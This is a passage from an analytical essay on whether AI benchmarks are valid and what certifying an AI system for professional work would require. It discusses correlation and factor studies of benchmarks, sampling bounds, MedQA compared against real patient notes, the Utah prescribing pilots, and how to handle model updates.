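| ARC-AGI-3 | Not reported | Ten first-time players per game, 486 people in all | Does not apply | Not reported | Number of actions |
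| V\* | Not reported | 99% published, 61% at best in a later study | 48 items, in the later study | Not reported | Response times and gaze, in the later study |

The largest gap is in the interview column. Without interviews or something similar, developers can easily miss false positives. SciPredict comes closest to filling this gap because its experts had to explain their answers.

Kang and colleagues ran the later study of V\* themselves, asking 153 people questions from ten visual benchmarks. People saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and got the question either before or after it. Their accuracy ranged from 67% when they glimpsed the image before getting the question to 81% when they got the question first and had unlimited viewing time. Of 20 models, 13 scored above 67%, but only six scored above 81%.

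Beating people who saw each picture for a twelfth of a second would not justify certifying a model, so it is fairer to compare the two conditions with unlimited viewing, which differed by only five percentage points. But on V\*, people scored 61% even in the best condition, compared with the published 99%. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen. A model that scores above 61% may therefore have had a better view of the picture than the people did.

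Kang and colleagues also report that human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when they switched from two answer options per question to the original set. Most of this drop occurs because guessing succeeds less often with more options. With unlimited viewing and the question shown first, accuracy fell from 73.6% with two options, where guessing gives 50%, to 57.8% with the original ones, where it gives about 25%. After the usual correction for guessing, people knew the answers to about 47% of the items with two options and 44% with the original ones.

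Two proposals would improve the human scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires testers to report the number and qualifications of the participants and also calls for details of how they recruited them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI system. Such a sample suits a claim about general human ability, but a model meant to read X-rays should be compared with radiologists. Neither proposal, as described here, would show how people arrive at their answers. A third proposal, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), recommends publishing results for each item, which researchers need to calculate discrimination or differential item functioning.

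Another option is to give models tests that already have good human data. Fang and colleagues gave models mathematics items from TIMSS, an international school survey, and compared their results with those of eighth-graders from 56 populations. However, the items may have been in the models' training data, because the survey's organisers had already released them.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

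Model scores are easier to collect than human data, and they allow the kind of check that the Massachusetts reading and mathematics tests passed. A strong correlation between tests of the same construct is evidence of convergent validity, and a weaker one between tests of different constructs is evidence of discriminant validity. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed comparing the two kinds of correlation, and the network account of validity relies on predictions about such correlations.

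Suppose five models take two tests of force, one multiple-choice and one with written answers, and two law tests. The table gives each model's rank on each test.

| Model | Force, multiple-choice | Force, written | Law test 1 | Law test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is

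ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. For the two force tests, Σd² = 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Law test 1 has a correlation of 0.3 with each force test. This is the pattern one would hope for if the force tests measure something that the law test does not.

Law test 2 has a correlation of 0.9 with each force test, so it agrees with them better than they agree with each other. On this evidence, all three tests could be measuring general ability, and the word "force" in the name of a test would tell a certifier very little. (Five models are far too few for a real study.)

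Campbell and Fiske also warned that the method of measurement can affect scores. Scores on two multiple-choice tests may correlate because some models are good at multiple choice, whatever the subject. Researchers can separate the effect of the construct from that of the method only if they measure each construct with several methods.

### Fifty-six benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Seventeen of the benchmarks concern capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 concern aspects of safety such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their developers say they measure, ranked the models on each one, and compared how strongly the rankings correlated within and between groups.

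The study first excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored hardly better than the median one. On the other four, the ranking of three models disagreed with an earlier study, apparently because some models had trouble with the answer format. One of these benchmarks, bAbI, had a serious scoring flaw. The instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed two, such as "west north" for a route, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

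Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, capability benchmarks correlated about as strongly across groups as within them, except for those on summarising texts. Desai and colleagues checked this using answers to individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gives each AI system a single ability for both, and another that gives it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two models predicted held-out answers, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one.

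Modeling a separate ability for each benchmark in a pair raised AUC by an average of 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks, and 0.011 for one of each. A reasoning benchmark had about as much in common with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark. This is good evidence that the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" do not separate two distinct abilities in these models, though it does not show which ability the benchmarks share.

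Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Correlations between benchmarks for bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues argue that "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviours, so the low correlations do not prove that the benchmarks are bad. Either way, a certifier can infer little from a good score on one bias benchmark about how a model would do on another.

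Desai and colleagues present refusal and over-refusal (declining harmless requests) as a pair that the benchmarks do keep apart. Modelling separate abilities raised AUC by 0.062 for such pairs, the largest gain in the study. But models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a single trait, caution, could explain both scores. A statistical model with one shared ability cannot represent an inverse relationship unless researchers first reverse one of the scores. They describe doing this for privacy and unsafe behaviour, but not for over-refusal, so the large gain may come from the direction of the scoring.

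Their most useful result concerns BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One of its items mentions only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also just reason badly. To test this, the researchers calculated

D = mean |ρ with reasoning benchmarks| − mean |ρ with other bias benchmarks|

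and found D = 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Accuracy on BBQ therefore goes together with reasoning scores more than with other measures of bias. An earlier study had suggested the same, so the researchers had a reason to expect it. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, and an improvement in it may just mean that the model reasons better.

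The researchers found a similar value, 0.14, for a fairness benchmark that seemed to track knowledge. This result is weaker evidence because they got the idea for the test from the same correlations they used to run it.

Desai and colleagues also conclude that scoring format is a better predictor than construct of which benchmarks agree. In a comparison of reasoning, reading-comprehension and refusal benchmarks, those that use a language model as judge formed a group of their own. But all the model-judged benchmarks concern refusal, and only one refusal benchmark uses multiple choice, so the data can hardly separate format from construct. The comparison within bias benchmarks is more convincing. A model's gender-bias result on one benchmark resembled its racial-bias result on the same benchmark more than its gender-bias result on another.

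### Taking model size into account

Kearns examined how much of the agreement between benchmarks arises because larger models do better at almost everything. Across 4,395 open models, the average rank correlation between 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict.

Children's test scores show a similar pattern. In a group of children aged six to sixteen, reading and mathematics scores correlate strongly because older children do better at both. The correlation is weaker among children of the same age, but it is better evidence of whether good readers are also good at mathematics. Model size is like age in that it helps to produce ability but is not an ability itself.

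Factor analysis, the method that physics education researchers used on the FCI, gave one dominant factor. It accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share, and a curve based on size could predict about half of the differences between models on it. Kearns therefore built size into the analysis. With a single ability, the model would be

ability = w × ln(number of parameters) + r

score = λ × ability + e

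where w is the effect of size, r is everything else that makes a model more or less able, λ is how strongly the task depends on the ability, and e is an error specific to the task. The real analysis had five abilities. It also transformed the scores, because accuracy levels off near the guessing rate and near 100%.

No factor dominated in this version. The three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and Kearns concluded that the single dominant factor had been a stand-in for size. The thesis's results do not support this explanation, because a version with transformed scores but without size gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor. Size explains part of the agreement between tasks, but an average correlation of 0.48 remains without it.

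Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. Their predictions were more accurate than an earlier method's on 12 of the 19 tasks, and their average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the earlier method. The difference in error was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

### Why the correlations are hard to read

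Other studies also find that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the shared variation across twelve benchmarks. These two results are not independent, because both use data from the website Artificial Analysis. *AGC-Bench* (2026) puts the figure for creativity tests at 81.5%, or 76.8% after correcting for abstract reasoning. The researchers see this as evidence of a separate creative ability, but correcting for one kind of reasoning may not remove everything that makes newer models better.

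The strength of a correlation also depends on which models researchers include. Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of a general ability and a skill that only that test requires. If the general ability has variance G and each skill has variance S, the correlation between the tests is

ρ = G / (G + S)

For models released over several years, G might be 9 and S might be 1, which gives a correlation of 0.9. For models released in the same month, G might be only 1, and with the same tests S would still be 1, which gives a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of 0.9 between a law benchmark and a physics benchmark across all models is therefore a poor reason to skip the law benchmark when choosing between two new models.

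Zhu used release dates to study this effect because developers rarely publish the size of their best models. Release dates predicted about half of the variation in the first factor. Correcting for them lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 complete sets of scores, the true change could be anywhere from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. The correction may also remove real improvement, because newer models are better partly for reasons that a test should detect.

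As with repeated runs of one chatbot, the number of models overstates how much information there is. The 53 models of Desai and colleagues belong to 31 families, and the thousands on Kearns's leaderboard share 64 architectures. If each family counted as one observation and the observed correlation among 31 families were 0.3, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.59. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when calculating uncertainty.

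Zhu tested whether four benchmarks of professional and multi-step work, which Zhu calls economic, measure something of their own. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. Zhu then predicted each of them from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The advantage of three factors disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well. The lack of a separate factor is compatible with the small gain from using three factors, because an ability can be too small to count as a factor and still improve a prediction slightly.

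### What benchmarks are good for without full validation

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". If scores on most benchmarks rise and fall together, even a poorly validated benchmark gives some idea of whether this year's models are better than last year's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes each model by a single number and finds that this number predicts most benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis that found a second pattern, in which some models are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. The single number would mislead someone who chose such a model to read diagrams.

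When a task matters in itself, testers don't need a theory of what ability the model is using. A company that needs a model to write database queries can test it on a fair sample of real requests and check whether the queries work. But fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

Validation also takes time that benchmark developers may not have. Developing the QCCS took about four years. Zhu cites a study in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks could no longer distinguish the best models from one another. A developer who spent four years on interviews and pilots might finish after the benchmark had stopped being useful. Bean and colleagues accept such trade-offs and ask developers to explain which checks they skipped.

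As with ImageNet, these defences work better for rankings than for certification. Zhu mentions a price index for AI built from benchmark scores. Leaving out the benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.998) but shifted the index by 0.49 a year on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.6. A shift of that size could decide whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark.

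## What certifying an AI system would need beyond a test score

Professions have long used exam scores to help decide who may treat patients or design buildings. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes how American professions make and defend that decision. A licence is a government's permission to do a job. A professional certificate usually shows a more advanced skill, such as a licensed doctor's skill in plastic surgery.

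### How professions justify an exam

Exam developers start by identifying the knowledge and skills that the job requires, and the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* advise them to survey practitioners. Typically, experts list the job's tasks, and a representative sample of practitioners rates the importance and frequency of each one. A list of separate tasks can miss the reasoning that connects them, so some developers draw up a grid of settings, such as an emergency department, and skills, such as communication. Margolis and colleagues consider the grid more suitable for complex professions.

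The developers then choose exam content that matches the results, limiting it to what is needed to protect the public. The American architects' exam, for example, concentrates on health, safety and welfare. Benchmark developers rarely start this way. Fewer than a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

A job analysis for an AI system that checks the loads on bridges would require asking engineers what the checking involves, which mistakes endanger people and which parts of the work a person will still do. That division of work can change what the exam has to cover. In 2014, a court ruled that a chiropractic college had to give a visually impaired student a sighted assistant to read X-rays. The ruling implies that chiropractors can delegate this skill, but whoever reads the X-rays still has to be good at it.

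Experts set the pass mark by judgement. The testing consultancy HumRRO (2019) recommends choosing experts who know people performing at or near the minimum standard. In a common method, each expert estimates the chance that a barely qualified person would answer each item correctly. If the average estimates for three items are 90%, 70% and 50%, the recommended pass mark is their mean, 70%. These estimates are hard to make for AI, because hardly anyone has worked with a range of AI systems that were only just good enough for a job. A mark set for people also relies on the assumption that someone who reaches it has the other abilities of a barely qualified person.

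An exam also has to be precise near the pass mark. Suppose the mark is 80%, and a candidate could answer 76% of all suitable items. This candidate has about a 20% chance of passing a 100-item exam, but only about a 3% chance of passing one with 400 items. Developers can gain precision by choosing the right items as well as by adding more. Under the two-parameter model of item response theory, the information an item gives about a test taker is

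a²P(1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the test taker's chance of answering correctly. The information is greatest when P is 50%, so the best items are those that about half of borderline candidates get right. Difficulties estimated from people carry over poorly to models, however, and an exam that is precise near the mark for doctors may not be precise there for an AI system.

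Interviews and process data seem to play a small part in all this, as they do in published validation research generally.

### Whether AI would face a stricter rule than people

A licensing board doesn't track candidates' eye movements or ask how they arrived at each answer. Defenders of AI systems can reasonably ask why a system with the same score should have to undergo experiments on its inputs and internal activity.

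A professional exam is only part of the evidence that a person is competent. Professions typically also require education and supervised experience, during which teachers and senior colleagues see how the candidate works. Examiners also know a lot about how people fail. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) point out that test developers refined medical licensing exams over decades by observing human performance. They see no compelling reason to assume that the same exams show whether a language model is ready to practise.

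I expect this reply to persuade most licensing boards, but it has limits. According to Margolis and colleagues, many certificates require neither education nor experience, so the exam is most of the evidence for those. A certifier would also be unfair to demand perfection from an AI system on tasks where qualified people make mistakes. Comparing the two on the same tasks would be better.

Scale is another reason for caution. A gap in a doctor's knowledge endangers that doctor's patients, while a gap in a widely used model affects everyone who relies on it. But testers can give a model thousands of tasks, which no licensing board could do with a doctor.

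People have also long disagreed about who should do the testing. Staff at professional schools often argue that a degree from an accredited programme should be enough. Critics reply that schools earn tuition fees by keeping weak students, and that the public needs an independent exam. AI developers who test their own products have a similar conflict of interest.

### How many tasks a certifier needs

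Suppose a certifier draws n tasks at random from all those a system will face, and the system gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make the perfect result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Different tasks, all correct | Failure rate could still be as high as |
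|---|---|
| 21 | 13.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An AI system could get a perfect score on the 21-item relativity inventory and still fail about 13% of comparable items. Even this estimate assumes that the developers drew the items at random from a larger pool, but they wrote them to cover particular misconceptions.

Repeating the items does not help. If a model answered each of the 21 items correctly 30 times, putting all 630 answers into the formula would give a limit of 0.5%, but the answers to one item are not independent. GPT-5.2 without reasoning failed the drone item in all 30 runs. If the developers had happened to leave that item out, no number of repeats of the others would have revealed the weakness. For scores that are not perfect, the standard error (SE) of the average shows the same thing:

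SE² = V₁/n + V₂/(nr)

V₁ is the variance in the model's accuracy between items, V₂ is the variance between runs of the same item, and r is the number of runs per item. Adding runs reduces only the second term.

The US standards agency, NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on all items of a certain kind, including those outside the benchmark. Executive Gov notes that the two can differ and that generalized accuracy needs a separate calculation. NIST tried a statistical method for estimating it on 22 models and three benchmarks, and the method often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques. But no statistical method can make up for a kind of task that is missing from the benchmark.

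Requiring 299 correct answers out of 299 would also fail many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted limit, would pass only 22% of the time. The certifier could instead use 628 tasks and allow up to two mistakes. This would give the same protection against a failure rate of 1%, and the good system would pass 39% of the time.

Rare but dangerous tasks need a separate sample. If they make up 0.2% of the work, a random sample of 299 tasks has a 55% chance of containing none of them, so a system that fails all such tasks could easily pass the test.

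### Medical benchmarks and real patients

The sampling calculation only covers tasks like those in the sample. Finding out whether a benchmark score extends to real work, the extrapolation step in Kane's argument, requires comparing the score with performance on that work. Alaa and colleagues did this for MedQA, a benchmark made from American medical licensing questions. For each question, they took the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten real patient notes in which a doctor had recorded it in the assessment and plan. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the notes.

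The last column of the table is a calculation from their other figures. If M is accuracy on MedQA, R is accuracy on the real cases, and α is accuracy on the real cases that match correctly answered questions, then accuracy on the remaining cases is

(R − Mα)/(1 − M)

This assumes that every question had the same number of cases.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, MedQA answer right | Real cases, MedQA answer wrong |
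|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLLama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

All seven models did worse on the real cases, and GPT-4's score fell the most. Llama 3 rose from sixth on MedQA to first on the real cases, while GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. The rank correlation between the two columns is about zero, although with only seven models the true value could be strongly positive or negative.

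Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct MedQA answer does not strongly predict success on similar patients, because α is only slightly higher than a model's accuracy on all the real cases. That comparison understates the effect because the overall figure already includes the cases that match correctly answered questions. The last two columns give a fairer comparison. They differ by 27 to 36 percentage points for four of the seven models, so those models' MedQA answers did help predict which cases they could handle. The prediction was still far too weak to justify a certificate, since even after a correct MedQA answer, no model was right on more than 56% of the matching cases.

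Part of the drop probably comes from the format, because MedQA offers answer options and a doctor's notes do not. The notes also mention many more medical concepts, a lot of them irrelevant to the decision, and GPT-4 often gave no answer to them. A model that suggested a different but acceptable drug would presumably also have lost credit. Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and all the models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. The method is still useful, and hospitals could apply it to newer models without sharing patient records by running public benchmarks on their own data and publishing only the results.

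Even if a certifier skips the benchmark and tests the model directly on real records, a model that reads them well may still be of little help to a patient who describes symptoms badly or misunderstands the advice. Kearns cites a 2025 paper with this conclusion as its title, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

### Supervised pilots in Utah

Utah has begun to give AI systems something like a junior doctor's supervised training. In a one-year pilot due to end on 5 October 2027, software from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. Supervision loosens in three stages:

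1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a second stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a somewhat different account, in which two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, later reviews are weekly, and the final stage consists of monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. A company can apply to leave the first stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its system's decisions over hundreds of cases and the system has missed no "hard stops", which are rules that block patients such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne, or send them to a human. After a severe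 adverse event, physicians go back to reviewing everything.

The 95% rule is a good test if there are enough cases. A system that physicians really agree with 90% of the time would reach 95% in about 6% of samples of 100 cases, and in well under 1% of samples of 300. The hard-stop rule is weaker than it looks, because only patients who should trigger a stop count as evidence. If there were 20 of them, catching all 20 would be compatible with missing up to 14% of such patients in future.

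Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A physician who sees the software's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it, and a treatment that two physicians approve may not work.

An earlier pilot shows how much a reported agreement rate depends on how agreement is counted. Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions, and Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. TechTarget reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. When it recommended renewal, at least one of two physicians agreed 97% of the time, according to Human Progress. If the two physicians judged independently and were equally likely to agree, each would have agreed only 83% of the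 time, since 1 − 0.17² is about 0.97. They probably tended to agree with the software on the same cases, which would put the rate for one physician between 83% and 97%.

When the software referred a patient to a physician, 69% of the physicians' reviews judged the referral appropriate and the rest judged it too cautious. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits.

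ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board asked in April 2026 for the pilot to be suspended, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

Utah originally let the software move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 for each group of medications. This is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of mostly common drugs would provide little evidence of how the software handles a rarely prescribed one.

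These pilots are much narrower than a medical licence, which lets a doctor practise any kind of medicine. Each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks for a limited time, and the state stresses that an agreement is not an endorsement. The narrow scope makes the evidence easier to collect because the certifier has far fewer kinds of task to sample.

### What official guidance asks for

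Governments have begun to publish guidance on evaluating AI, but it mostly concerns how to run a test and report the result. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and analysing the results. The guide's practices are voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate goal.

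Nine countries and the EU went into more detail in July, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They ask outside evaluators to:

- define the construct precisely and state what the test leaves out
- justify the benchmark's relevance to real-world use
- inspect the items by hand where possible
- check that the items are varied and numerous enough
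- consider the risk that the model saw them in training
- compare automatic grading with human judgements on a representative sample.

Test developers would recognise most of this list as ordinary validation. However, the guidance does not cover how to interpret the results or assess whether a system can work at a professional level, both of which a certifier needs to know.

The EU has gone further for the most capable models. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results under test conditions also hold in the real world, which is what the MedQA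 comparison examined. But the chapter is about severe risks from powerful models, so a developer could satisfy it without showing that a model is competent at any particular job.

NIST is also working on two problems that matter for certification. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that it has launched a testing programme that uses exclusive data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* adds that models do not see the data in advance and that the first tests are for models that process images. Withholding the data should greatly reduce contamination. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they use an AI system. For a system that works alongside a professional, uplift may be more relevant than the system's score on its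 own.

### When the model changes

A company can replace the model behind a product overnight, whereas a doctor's skills usually change slowly. Gemini 3 Pro's successor did much better on one item of the relativity inventory but worse on the drone item. The test settings had also changed, which is a reason to certify the whole configuration, including the settings and the surrounding software.

The Utah rules do not explicitly cover model updates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla Health to follow the methods in its approved proposal, and any amendment needs the written consent of all parties. Whether a new model counts as an amendment depends on how precisely the proposal describes the software. The office's general answers about the pilots do not mention model updates. Once its rules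 for high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act will require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", so there could be a similar argument about whether smaller updates qualify.

Comparing the total scores of the old and new versions is not a sufficient check. If b is the number of items that only the old version answered correctly, c is the number that only the new version answered correctly, and n is the number of items, accuracy changes by

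(c − b)/n

If b = c = 20, the score stays the same, but the new version fails 20 tasks that users have learned to trust it with. A certifier should examine those 20 items individually and also test the new version on fresh items, since the old ones may have entered its training data. Until the results are in, it would be sensible to return the system to the first stage of supervision, as Utah requires after a severe adverse event.

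Frequent updates also create many chances to pass by luck. A version with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting 299 out of 299 tasks right. If a company submits 20 such versions, each tested on a new set, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The certifier needs to know about every attempt, including failures. If a version passes after several failed attempts, the certifier should require it to pass again on new tasks.
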